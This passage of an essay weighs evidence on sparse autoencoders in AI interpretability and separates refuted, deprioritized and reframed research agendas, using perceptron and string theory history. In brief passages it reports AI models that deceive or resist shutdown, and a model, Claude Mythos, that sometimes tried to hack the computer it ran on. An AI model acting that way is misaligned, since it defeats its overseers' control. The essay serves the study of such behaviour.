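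The claim that neurons are generally too mixed to interpret therefore looks false. This conclusion is less secure than the one about baselines, because most of the detailed evidence comes from a few models. inneratom-ai also measured that larger models use many more neurons at each step, and a dictionary might help by grouping neurons that work together. That would make a dictionary convenient, but the original argument was that interpretation required one.

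Most of these results came out after DeepMind made its decision, so they can't have been among its reasons. The results do make SAEs harder to justify now, because neurons need no extra training.

### DeepMind's stated reasons

The DeepMind team began its project reasoning that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that only pretends to be aligned, they should already make something possible that wasn't possible before. The team would have been satisfied with a result close to the baseline if the SAE was doing something different. When the SAE probes clearly fell short, Smith and colleagues called the results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own".

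Smith and colleagues considered this result alongside other groups' failures in probing, steering and unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). They also listed defects in the SAEs themselves, such as weak activations that often seemed meaningless and latents that could fail to respond to text containing their concept. No single failure was strong evidence against SAEs, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited them. But the group argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should have been easier to find convincing cases where SAEs beat other methods.

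This inference is reasonable only if researchers had tested SAEs where they were most likely to help. Most of the tests used an SAE to find or manipulate a concept that somebody had already named, and the team expected SAEs to be more useful for exploring mysterious failures. The lack of successes is therefore strong evidence against SAEs as an all-purpose improvement, but much weaker evidence against using them for exploration.

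The conclusions in the March 2025 announcement were about as strong as this allows. The team thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon and plausibly never would. It speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in them, but said it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs". It still considered future SAE work valuable, and advised other researchers to study what limits SAEs instead of making small improvements in reconstruction. It planned next to compare models with one another, interpret models deliberately trained to deceive, and study models that reason at length.

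In December the team restated its decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, saying it had deprioritized SAEs because they "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment", not because it thought they were useless. The team now called SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but said that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it instead. It also observed that a newcomer could have a large impact much more easily by interpreting reasoning models, which few people had studied, than by working on SAEs. This would be a good reason to work on something else even if SAEs did everything their supporters hoped.

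The team's actions fit this description. Later that month it released a large new collection of SAEs and related tools, which it would hardly have trained if it believed it had refuted SAEs. The collection covered every layer of ten models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, and some of the dictionaries had about a million latents. The team had used a version of the Matryoshka method to reduce feature absorption, and had tuned SAEs for the chat models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on such tools remains deprioritized, but says the team hopes others will find them useful. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain the release as a response to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviors.

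Other groups have also continued to develop the method. In June 2026, members of Anthropic's fellowship program presented a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, in the company's *Circuits Updates* and described SAEs as a valuable tool.

Deprioritization is therefore the right word for what DeepMind did, and the team used it too. Its two conditions for returning to SAEs show that its reasons were mixed. The first is significant progress on the core defects, which would be new evidence about what SAEs can do. The second is a particularly important and tractable research direction, which could appear without such evidence, because a new safety problem could make today's SAEs more useful without improving them.

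The claim that the field over-invested in SAEs is the least supported part of the argument. Smith and colleagues present it as speculation and give no estimate of how many people were working on SAEs or how many would have been appropriate. Someone could accept all their experimental results and still think the field had put about the right amount of effort into SAEs.

### The exchange between Marks and Nanda

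When the announcement came out, Sam Marks challenged the link between the probing experiment and the claims about SAEs. The argument he objected to runs roughly as follows:

1. If SAEs broke activations down completely into crisp concepts, a probe restricted to a few latents would generalize better than an ordinary linear probe.
2. The restricted probe generalized worse.
3. Therefore SAEs do not break activations down in this way.

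Nobody disputed the result in step 2, but Marks rejected step 1. He argued that even if a perfect SAE listed every concept correctly, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might still have no advantage. He thought the experiment had instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of concepts from a sensible list, a hypothesis that isn't really about SAEs or even neural networks.

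Marks is right that step 1 needs this extra assumption. But the DeepMind team also ran a test that doesn't need it, training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the original activations. If the decomposition were complete, this probe should have done about as well as one trained on the activations themselves. It did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts. This is direct evidence against completeness, at least for the SAE the team tested, even if Marks is right about sparse classifiers.

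Marks also disagreed about what the failure should count against. He argued that if knowing which concepts a model uses doesn't help anyone build a better classifier, any other method of finding those concepts would have failed too, and the result would reflect on interpretability in general. He added that there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task, and that he was disappointed in how researchers had been choosing tasks.

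Nanda answered that several things together had changed his mind, not the probing experiment alone. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, defects kept surfacing in SAEs, and the few successes were either niche or "just in the domain of discovery". His teammates disagreed about how much the probing result should count. He himself would have been content if SAEs had come a close second, but he thought the large gap meant that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because the model had no such concept or because the SAEs were bad.

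Marks was attacking an inference about whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. Nanda does little to defend step 1 in his reply, but he doesn't need to, because he was mainly defending a decision about how much effort SAEs deserved. If linear probes detect harmful requests and SAEs don't, that is a reason to put less work into SAEs as practical tools, whatever the explanation.

Combining many results helps only if they don't all depend on the same doubtful assumption. In the probing, steering and unlearning experiments, different as they were, a person always chose the concept in advance. If SAEs are bad at that kind of task in particular, the failures are less independent than they look. But Nanda also listed concepts missing from the dictionary and latents that often fail to respond to their own concept. These defects are evidence against the claim that SAEs give a complete and crisp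 decomposition, no matter which tasks people choose. His combined evidence is therefore strong against that claim, but it is of little use for judging whether SAEs can discover concepts that nobody chose in advance.

Marks agreed that poor reconstruction and blurry latents count against SAEs specifically. When a method unrelated to interpretability works just as well, he thought people should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary. His example was semantic search, which did well in the game where investigators looked for a model's hidden objective. When the competing method is itself arguably a form of interpretability, such as inspecting what a linear probe responds to, the credit mostly moves from SAEs to that method.

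By this standard, the probes in DeepMind's main experiment don't count as interpretability, because the team used them only as classifiers. Their success would therefore count against interpretability in general. A researcher who had worked on the early DeepMind experiments agreed with most of what Marks wrote and had become less optimistic about interpretability, but still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them. The same result can be a reason to expect less from interpretability as a whole and a reason to think too much of its research goes into SAEs.

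Marks suggested a fairer test, in which people use their understanding to keep or discard particular latents. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar. They kept only the most relevant latent, which helped on two tasks and lends modest support to Marks's suggestion.

A reader suggested a test still more favorable to SAEs, in which they would predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. The SAE might have learned the model's own notion of harmfulness, which the reader called "schmarmful" and which might differ slightly from the dataset's. A linear probe trained on the dataset's labels would then outperform the SAE even if the SAE described the model better. The DeepMind team had labeled prompts harmful whether or not the model refused them, so the labels recorded human judgment, not the model's. If SAEs find the concepts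 a model uses, they should do well at predicting its behavior.

The two sides ended up closer than they had seemed. A member of the DeepMind team described SAEs as a neat way to make partial sense of activations, more like clustering than finding a model's true directions. Marks agreed, and said that people who had hoped for exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability probably did need to change their views a lot.

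### The discovery defense

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, try to reconcile the good and bad results. They observe that SAEs lost in tests where the concept was an input, chosen in advance, as when looking for basketball players or making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs did well when the concept was the output, as when researchers ask what makes people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones.

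Their main example is a study led by Movva. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, such as headlines, and picked out the latents that best predicted how much engagement a headline got. A language model then described each of these latents in words, producing hypotheses such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". The method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including prompting a language model for ideas and using the same text representations without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

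Another example comes from research on how a language model writes rhymes. The model had completed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Right after the first line, before it had written any of the second, a latent for "rabbit" was already active, which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme ahead. Later experiments in which the researchers intervened on the model confirmed this. (They used a close relative of SAEs, which Peng and colleagues count as the same family.)

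Peng and colleagues also explain why the same flaws would matter less for discovery. A latent that misses a third of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it may be good enough as a source of ideas. Once it has pointed a researcher to protests, the researcher can label the headlines directly to check whether the pattern is real, and no longer needs the latent. This gives a reason for the distinction besides how neatly it sorts the results.

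The defense is partly a reframing, since it judges SAEs by the ideas they suggest rather than by how accurately they represent a model. But discovery was one of the original goals, so Peng and colleagues are keeping that goal and dropping others. They also revise an auxiliary assumption by denying that detection and steering fairly test everything SAEs can do. Neither argument supports the claims about true concepts or complete decomposition, which they don't try to defend.

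They also claim that SAEs discover things better than the alternatives do, which experiments could show to be false. The evidence for this claim is still thin, and Movva helped write both the defense and its main supporting study. The hidden-objective game is less convincing than it first looked because the investigators had access to training data that included obviously suspicious documents. Nanda and colleagues note that some of the solutions amounted to a fancy semantic search, and doubt that this would work on a real case. The DeepMind team member who compared SAEs to clustering considered it unclear whether they suggest better hypotheses than methods that neither look inside the model nor need expensive training first. Neurons are now another alternative that SAEs would have to outperform.

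The division between known and unknown concepts also leaves out the use Marks considers most valuable. He guessed that about 35% of interpretability's expected value came from finding unanticipated problems, and that more came from cases where people know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might give the answer people believe is correct, or the answer it represents internally as correct. The two match on questions where people know the answer, so no labeled examples separate them. One commenter doubted that suitable data would often be missing if developers put enough effort into creating it. When it is missing, the concept is still known in Peng and colleagues' sense, but a linear probe has no suitable data to train on.

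Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. In December 2025, DeepMind already held a very similar view of the facts. The two groups mainly disagree about how much effort a good discovery tool deserves, and more experiments on detection wouldn't settle that.

### The curved-structure defense

A different defense attributes the problem to the assumption that each concept corresponds to one direction. Some concepts seem to lie along curves instead. When a language model processes the days of the week, its activations form a loop, with neighboring days next to each other. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar manifolds (roughly, smooth curves or surfaces) in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures and colors. When they moved the activations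 gradually from the center of one day's cluster to the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

This could cause trouble. Suppose the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78), and an SAE has one latent for each day. To turn Monday into Tuesday, someone adds the Tuesday latent at strength 1. The result is about (1.62, 0.78), which points halfway between the two days and is 1.8 times as far from the center as any real day. Adding more of the Tuesday latent improves the direction but moves the point even farther from the circle. To reach Tuesday, they would also have to subtract the Monday latent.

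Another SAE might place its latents between the days and reconstruct the circle equally well, yet share no latents with the first. Bhalla and colleagues think this helps explain why dictionaries change from one training run to the next. They offer similar explanations for why steering with one latent is unreliable and why people struggle to describe individual latents that make sense only as a group.

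Ideally, an SAE would represent a whole shape with a small fixed group of latents, or give each latent its own clearly defined stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs tended to do a muddled mixture of the two, which they call dilution. They developed a method that searches for groups of latents that tend to fire together or tend not to. It recovered the right shapes from artificial data, and on real models it found both familiar shapes and new ones. But they consider it unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things, and they recommend it only until there is a better tool.

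The defense also leaves important failures unexplained. In DeepMind's experiment, a linear probe, which uses a single direction, detected harmful requests almost perfectly. The information was therefore easy to read without following any curve, yet the SAE lost some of it. Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial data entirely from straight directions, so curvature can't explain why most SAE designs missed the great majority of the features.

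Poor selection of latents is a competing explanation for the weak steering results. Several groups got much better results from single latents by choosing ones with a strong effect on the output. If curvature is the main obstacle, single latents chosen this way should still work worse for concepts with a continuous order, such as temperature, than for concepts without one. Researchers could check this by sorting a steering benchmark's concepts into these two groups before running it.

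The defense therefore revises an auxiliary assumption, that a concept is a single direction, and adds testable claims. Whether it also changes the agenda's core depends on what a researcher wanted from SAEs. For someone who used them for rough clustering, looking at groups of latents is a small adjustment. Someone who hoped each latent would be one of the model's true concepts has to give that up, because Bhalla and colleagues propose geometric shapes as the basic units of interpretability. Future methods built around such shapes might not be SAEs.

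Three of the researchers on this paper, Kowal, McGrath and Lewis, also worked on the Goodfire study that came a few months later and presented neurons as meaningful units. Each unit may be useful for a different purpose, but having two candidates makes the search for one true list of concepts look even less promising.

### A verdict on each claim

The verdicts below apply to the SAEs and models that researchers had tested by December 2026. The confidence levels are judgments, not calculated probabilities. The last row covers whether further SAE research is worth pursuing, which was the question behind DeepMind's decision.

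| Claim | Outcome | Confidence | Reopening condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs recover the one true set of a model's concepts | Refuted for current SAEs; nobody knows whether such a set exists | High for current SAEs, low for future ones | Separately trained SAEs agree on their latents and on when each is active, and those latents predict the model's behavior in new situations |
| SAEs give a complete decomposition | Refuted for current SAEs; DeepMind and Anthropic have deprioritized the wider goal | High for current SAEs, moderate that the gap will persist | The remaining error shrinks toward zero, and probes work as well on reconstructions as on the original activations |
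| Latents beat simple baselines on practical tasks | Refuted as a general claim; true of a few tasks | High for detection, moderate for steering | SAEs win on a varied set of tasks that researchers chose in advance, against well-tuned baselines |
| SAEs help find things nobody was looking for | Supported, and now the main purpose for many users after a partial reframing | High that they help, low that they beat cheaper methods | The question is still open; direct comparisons with semantic search, neurons and prompting would help answer it |
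| Neurons are too mixed to interpret, so researchers need a learned dictionary | Probably refuted as a general claim | Moderate | The neuron results fail in other models, or important concepts turn up that only a dictionary can reveal |
| Improving SAEs deserves as much effort as it received before March 2025 | Deprioritized by DeepMind | High that this is the right label, low on whether the whole field had over-invested | Someone makes significant progress on the core defects or finds an important, tractable use for SAEs |

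## What goes wrong when the three are confused

Most people remember a research agenda as a success or a failure rather than as a list of separate verdicts, and that memory can guide what they fund and study for decades. The best-known example in AI is the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s.

### What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

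A perceptron takes its input from a grid of points, each either on or off. Association units each receive signals from a few of these points through fixed connections. An output unit computes a weighted sum of the association units' signals and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 points and 512 association units, with at most 40 connections into each unit. Training adjusted only the output unit's weights. Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights could perform a task, training would find one in a finite number of steps.

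In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied tasks that no set of weights could perform. The simplest example is exclusive-or, where a unit with two inputs should fire only if exactly one of them is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must not fire, so t can't be negative. With one input on, the unit must fire, so a and b must each exceed t. Since t isn't negative, a + b also exceeds t, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

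Parity extends this task to a whole grid, where the perceptron must determine whether the number of active points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that it can do so only if at least one association unit receives signals from every point. That defeats the purpose of the design, which was to combine many small, local observations.

They also studied connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. One example is a long figure in two pieces, with ends so far apart that no association unit covers both. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two. To detect the join when only one end changes, the units covering that end must push the total above the threshold. When both ends change, the total rises even further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends of the figure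 as the inputs.

A network with one extra unit between the inputs and the output can compute exclusive-or. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives 1 from each active input. The extra unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it sends −2 to the output unit. The total is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output unit does not fire. Researchers knew this in the 1960s, but they had no reliable way to train networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert had no theorem against such networks, only an intuitive judgment that extending the perceptron to more layers would be sterile.

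### How the proofs became a verdict on neural networks

The people who built perceptrons already knew that one layer wasn't enough. J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to make the point in a 1961 review. A year later Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen open problems, including training more layers and separating a figure from its background.

Most of the field had also left before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried for years to train several layers and failed. By the mid-1960s the group was having much more success with adaptive antennas, which tune out interference, and Widrow later recalled that this made stopping work on neural networks an easy choice. Researchers at the nearby Stanford Research Institute left too. Rosenblatt carried on, but he couldn't get the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that his office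 had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while the defense agency ARPA could pay millions. Denicoff thought Rosenblatt never got that much because he wasn't promising large practical benefits.

Even so, many people came to believe that Minsky and Papert had ended neural network research with a proof. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that their book had demonstrated "something much less than this". He conceded that it was misleading to suggest one-layer networks were the heart of the approach. He also admitted to some hostility, partly because he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. But more than half the book was about things perceptrons could do. Papert blamed the broader reading on a habit among AI researchers of looking for one mechanism that explains all intelligence. People with that habit will take a precise account of what a mechanism can't do as a reason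 to reject it altogether.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, gives more weight to institutions. In the official history, the proofs showed that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this account resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of writing programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. As symbolic AI was becoming the established approach, with its own funding and authorities, the official history helped justify its position.

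Olazaran finds considerable room for different interpretations among the researchers themselves. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block, for example, replied in 1970 that perceptron researchers had always seen the one-layer machine as a first step. He also pointed out that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots, so a model of human perception needn't either. People could disagree about what the theorems meant for the future of neural networks, but not about whether a one-layer perceptron with local units can compute parity.

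Interest in neural networks returned in the 1980s, when researchers began training several layers with backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight accordingly. One such network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 rounds of training. Papert asked whether people should be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly, and he thought the claims for the new methods were seriously exaggerated. Today's large language models are multilayer networks trained with backpropagation.

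Minsky and Papert refuted specific claims about one-layer perceptrons, and their proofs still held after neural networks revived. Widrow and the funding agencies deprioritized the wider agenda because nobody could train more layers and other work looked more promising. Cheaper computing and a method for training more layers were both good reasons to reconsider that decision. The official history confused the proofs with the decision, so people who relied on it had no reason to watch for either change.

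### Treating a deprioritized idea as false

People who mistake a deprioritized idea for a false one can overlook an advance that would justify returning to it. In his 1974 doctoral thesis, Paul Werbos described how to use backpropagation to train neural networks, and hardly anyone noticed for about a decade. Researchers who believed that Minsky and Papert had ruled out all neural networks had little reason to look for a way to train them. Nobody can say how much of the delay was due to this belief. Computers were also slow, and one of Rosenblatt's former funders thought that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the 1960s.

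A community can drop a good idea too early even if everyone reasons sensibly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with a model in which scientists repeatedly use whichever of two methods seems better, then update their opinions based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If a run of bad luck makes the better method look worse, everyone may abandon it. It then produces no new results, so nobody discovers the mistake.

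A simplified version with invented numbers shows how communication matters. Suppose an established method works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. Two laboratories try the new method ten times each and will drop it if it succeeds less than half the time. If they decide together from all twenty results, there is a 13% chance that they both drop it. If they decide separately, each has a 17% chance of dropping it, but the chance that both do is only about 3%. As long as one laboratory continues, it can still discover the mistake. But laboratories that decide separately will disagree more often, and one of them will then spend longer on the worse method. Zollman found the same tradeoff in his model, where less connected communities were more reliable but slower. Other philosophers later found that the benefit appears mainly when the problem is hard,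 for example because the two methods are almost equally good.

Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Palmer's result looked like a refutation, but it depended on the auxiliary assumption that his stain would reveal any bacteria present.

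Confusing a dropped method with a false claim would worsen the problem in Zollman's model, though nobody in the model does this. Suppose a laboratory dropped the new method after four successes in ten attempts. If it remembers that result, it should try the method again once the cost per attempt falls more than 20% below that of the established one, because the new method would then seem to offer more successes for the same money. It would see no reason to try again at any price if it remembered only that the method doesn't work.

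### Calling a refuted claim "not a priority"

The opposite mistake is to call a refuted idea deprioritized, which is easy to do out of politeness. A researcher who says an idea is "not a priority right now" offends nobody and doesn't have to defend a judgment about whether it is true. But other people may keep relying on a claim they should have given up.

For example, a team might abandon contrast-consistent search only because a newer method was more accurate, and still believe that few features besides truth are logically consistent. Farquhar and colleagues refuted that claim, so if the team based its next method on it, that method would have the same flaw.

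SAEs carry a similar risk. Someone who has heard only that DeepMind deprioritized them might assume that an SAE's dictionary covers everything a model could be thinking. If they then found no active latents related to deception, they might conclude that the model is being honest. That conclusion would be unjustified, because the dictionary may not contain the relevant concept, or its latent may have failed to respond.

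A refuted claim can also come back when a larger agenda succeeds. Minsky and Papert were wrong to be pessimistic about multilayer networks, but their theorems about one-layer perceptrons still hold. Anyone who thinks the revival of neural networks refuted those theorems too will expect one-layer perceptrons to do things they can't.

### Counting a change of goal as success

After Widrow left neural networks, the learning rule that he and his student Marcian Hoff had invented for them became very successful for other purposes. Engineers used it to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone calls and to help modems adapt to each line, and Widrow won a major engineering prize for this kind of work. These uses would be odd evidence that his neural network agenda had succeeded in the 1960s, since he still couldn't train more than one layer.

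Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was useful, but even the DeepMind team doesn't count it as mechanistic interpretability, because its main purpose was control rather than understanding. Yogesh similarly writes of tools that answer questions about a model's activations that "usefulness is not the same as understanding". Such tools may deserve more funding than attempts at complete understanding, but their success doesn't show that complete understanding is any closer.

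### Counting a change of goal as proof that critics were right

Critics can make the corresponding mistake, as a comment on DeepMind's December 2025 announcement illustrates. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it under the name Dan H. The Dan H profile on the Effective Altruism Forum links to his website, and another comment from the account mentions a proposal he developed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks thanked Neel Nanda for announcing the change openly, since most people "pivot quietly". He wrote that he had been skeptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems for that reason. He thought the approach had dominated for too long and the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". He also thought the community should examine its reasoning and its tendency to worship geniuses.

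Hendrycks had made the full argument seven months earlier in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). It compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't try to predict by following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. Shortening it means leaving out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

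Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that looked promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the Chinchilla model that performed one task, but those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead, an approach called representation engineering. They would reduce the resources for mechanistic interpretability but don't ask everyone to stop.

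The DeepMind announcement supports much of this. A team with strong reasons to want reverse-engineering to succeed had found its progress disappointing and advised most newcomers to work on something else. Hendrycks had published his doubts beforehand, so he deserves credit for the forecast. The announcement's main success story is also closer to representation engineering than to reverse-engineering, because Anthropic's researchers found their steering direction by comparing activations on two prompts. Hendrycks and Nanda's team now largely agree on where the next researcher should work.

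But the announcement gives much less support to his explanation, that models are too complex for people to reverse-engineer. A team might change course because its goal is impossible, or because the goal is possible but would take too long. Suppose this team would change course with probability 0.9 if the goal were impossible, and with probability 0.6 if it were possible but needed another twenty years. Someone who began with a 50% chance that the goal was impossible should raise that to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. These numbers are invented, but the change will be modest whenever the team would probably change course in either case. The evidence about saliency maps and Chinchilla bears much more directly on his explanation than the team's decision does.

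"Entirely foreseeable" is also too strong. Slow progress on reverse-engineering may have been predictable, but part of the team's case was that models had started to behave in ways that gave researchers better problems to work on, and it would have been hard to know in 2021 when that would happen. The team also disagrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists partial successes, such as discovering that a model plans ahead and helping to explain why some models deceive or resist shutdown. Hendrycks could reply that these benefits were too small for the money spent, but that is an argument about priorities, and supporting it would require an estimate of what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

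### Turning a funding judgment into a death notice

As a story passes from specialists to the public, it usually loses the details of who decided what and for how long. Two months after DeepMind's team cut back its research on SAEs, Hendrycks and Hiscott opened an article by saying that Google DeepMind had deprioritized mechanistic interpretability. Further down, they describe the decision more accurately, as one about SAEs, but many readers remember only the opening. The difference matters because the team was still doing other interpretability work. It doesn't regard SAEs as reverse-engineering, because it thinks they leave far too much error.

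Nanda's remark that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead" is easily shortened to "dead" in the same way, which loses most of what he said. The summary of his July 2025 interview with Wiblin adds that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still be helpful when combined with other methods.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a guide for general readers, does better than most. It says that after the disappointments of 2024 and 2025 researchers "abandoned the hope of One True Technique", but it also explains that SAEs are still good enough for some everyday work. Anthropic used one to investigate why its model Claude Mythos sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. Latents for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. When researchers suppressed them, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been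 using those concepts to recognize what it shouldn't do. Still, the guide's wording makes abandoning that hope sound like a decision by the whole field, when some people, including Leo Gao at OpenAI, continued to pursue full understanding.

Retellings have exaggerated the perceptron story even more. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) describes the common belief that Minsky and Papert's book led to an "AI winter", with no AI research for a decade and a half. Papert recalled that symbolic AI in fact did very well in the decade after the book. Research on neural networks did shrink, but the decline began before the book appeared.

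Such retellings affect which projects people choose. A student who hears that an agenda is dead won't apply to work on it, and a funder may reject a proposal without reading it. Fewer people then produce results, and the lack of results seems to confirm that the agenda is dead.

### The string theory dispute

Specialists also mix up belief and effort when they argue with each other. String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and might unite gravity with the other forces of nature. Direct tests would need far more energy than any particle accelerator can supply. The theory also has roughly 10^500 possible solutions, and nobody knows which, if any, describes the universe. Even so, many physicists have spent their careers on it. The physicist Lee Smolin blames groupthink and career pressures, and has compared the theory to intelligent design. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned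 philosopher, argues that string theorists have adopted new and legitimate ways of assessing a theory without experiments.

Cabrera argues in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that both sides of the string theory debate confuse justification with pursuit. Critics point out that experiments haven't confirmed the theory, which is a good reason not to believe it, and conclude that physicists should work on it less. Defenders give good reasons to work on it but present them as reasons to trust it. When Dawid writes that physicists have "a high degree of trust" in the theory, he could mean that they think it is true or that they think it deserves more work.

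For example, one of Dawid's arguments is that string theory is the only serious candidate for uniting the forces. Cabrera suggests treating this as a reason to pursue the theory. Physicists who want a unified theory and have only one plausible approach have a good reason to try it. The lack of alternatives is much weaker evidence that the theory is true, since physicists may not have thought of the right one yet.

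This distinction clears up some of the dispute, but probably not all. Smolin also wants physicists to develop theories they can test with present technology. He could accept everything Cabrera says about belief and still think that string theory takes up too much of physicists' time. Cabrera doesn't compare his explanation with Smolin's, and allows that social pressures may have played some part. Even if physicists agree that the theory is unconfirmed, they still have to decide how many people should work on it.

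String theory also went through a reframing. Physicists first proposed it around 1970 as a theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. It failed at that, and physicists adopted the theory of quarks instead. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz suggested that string theory might describe gravity. Even if it does, it will still have failed at its original purpose, and that failure is little evidence about whether it can describe gravity.

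### What a combined tally hides

These mistakes distort people's sense of how disputes end. Suppose a historian checks how many of 20 agendas that fell out of favor were later revived. A reframed agenda counts as revived if researchers returned to its original goal.

| Outcome | Agendas | Later revived | Revival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Deprioritized | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Reframed | 5 | 1 | 20% |
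| All | 20 | 5 | 25% |

The combined rate of 25% is too high for refuted and reframed agendas and too low for deprioritized ones. If the historian also says that evidence settled all 20 cases, that is a large exaggeration, because evidence settled only 3 (15%).

The combined rate can also lead a funder to skip a worthwhile search. Suppose rechecking an old agenda costs 1 unit, and finding one that is ready for revival is worth 3.5 units. Rechecking all 20 would cost 20 units and bring in 5 × 3.5 = 17.5, so a funder who knew only the combined rate would recheck none of them. But rechecking just the 12 deprioritized agendas would cost 12 units and bring in 14.

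Using the wrong labels is even more misleading than combining the groups. If the historian records the 12 deprioritized agendas as refuted, the refuted group grows to 15, of which 4 came back, so more than a quarter of refutations appear not to last. Supporters of a false idea could cite this as a reason for hope, even though nobody had overturned any of the refutations. The perceptron story encourages the same error if people tell it as a case where a mathematical proof held back neural network research until it recovered anyway.

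Real figures would be less tidy. Three refutations are too few to show that the revival rate is zero, because even a true rate of 20% would produce no revivals among three cases about half the time. The historian would also have to choose how long to wait, since an agenda that looks finished after ten years may return after twenty. Finally, the historian would need to assign the labels without knowing which agendas came back, or they might call an agenda deprioritized because it later succeeded.

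### Cases that mix all three

One possible objection is that the tally is unrealistic because it gives each agenda just one label. Perceptron research involved a refutation, several decisions to leave, and an algorithm that was put to another use. DeepMind's work on SAEs was similarly mixed. If most real cases are mixed, sorting them into three groups may lose as much information as it provides.

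This is a good objection to labeling whole agendas, but people can label each claim and decision separately. For perceptrons, the claim that local units can compute parity was refuted, Widrow's decision to leave was a deprioritization, and the use of his learning rule in telephones was a reframing. Someone who keeps these apart can accept the proof about parity and still try to train more layers. The distinction is therefore most useful in mixed cases, because a single label for the whole agenda will be wrong about some part of it.

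Sometimes people won't have enough information to tell the three apart. Nate Soares, for example, couldn't say why MIRI's 2017 projects had failed. It is better to admit this than to choose a label. Writing "we stopped and don't know why it wasn't working" instead of "it failed" lets the next researcher know that the theory is still untested.

### Whether funders need more than a ranking

A funder might reply that none of this matters in practice, because a proposal that ranks fifteenth when there is money for ten won't be funded, whatever the reason for its rank. Funders also constantly hear from people who say they need just one more year. Denicoff said he had heard this many times, and he thought most of the progress in any program came within its first few years.

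The funder is right that a ranking is enough for a single round of grants, but it causes problems in the next round. A proposal that ranked low because it needed too much computing power may belong near the top once computing is cheaper, while one that rested on a refuted claim should stay low. The ranking alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the funder has to either reassess every old proposal or ignore them all. Recording the main reason for each rejection in a sentence would avoid this with little extra work.

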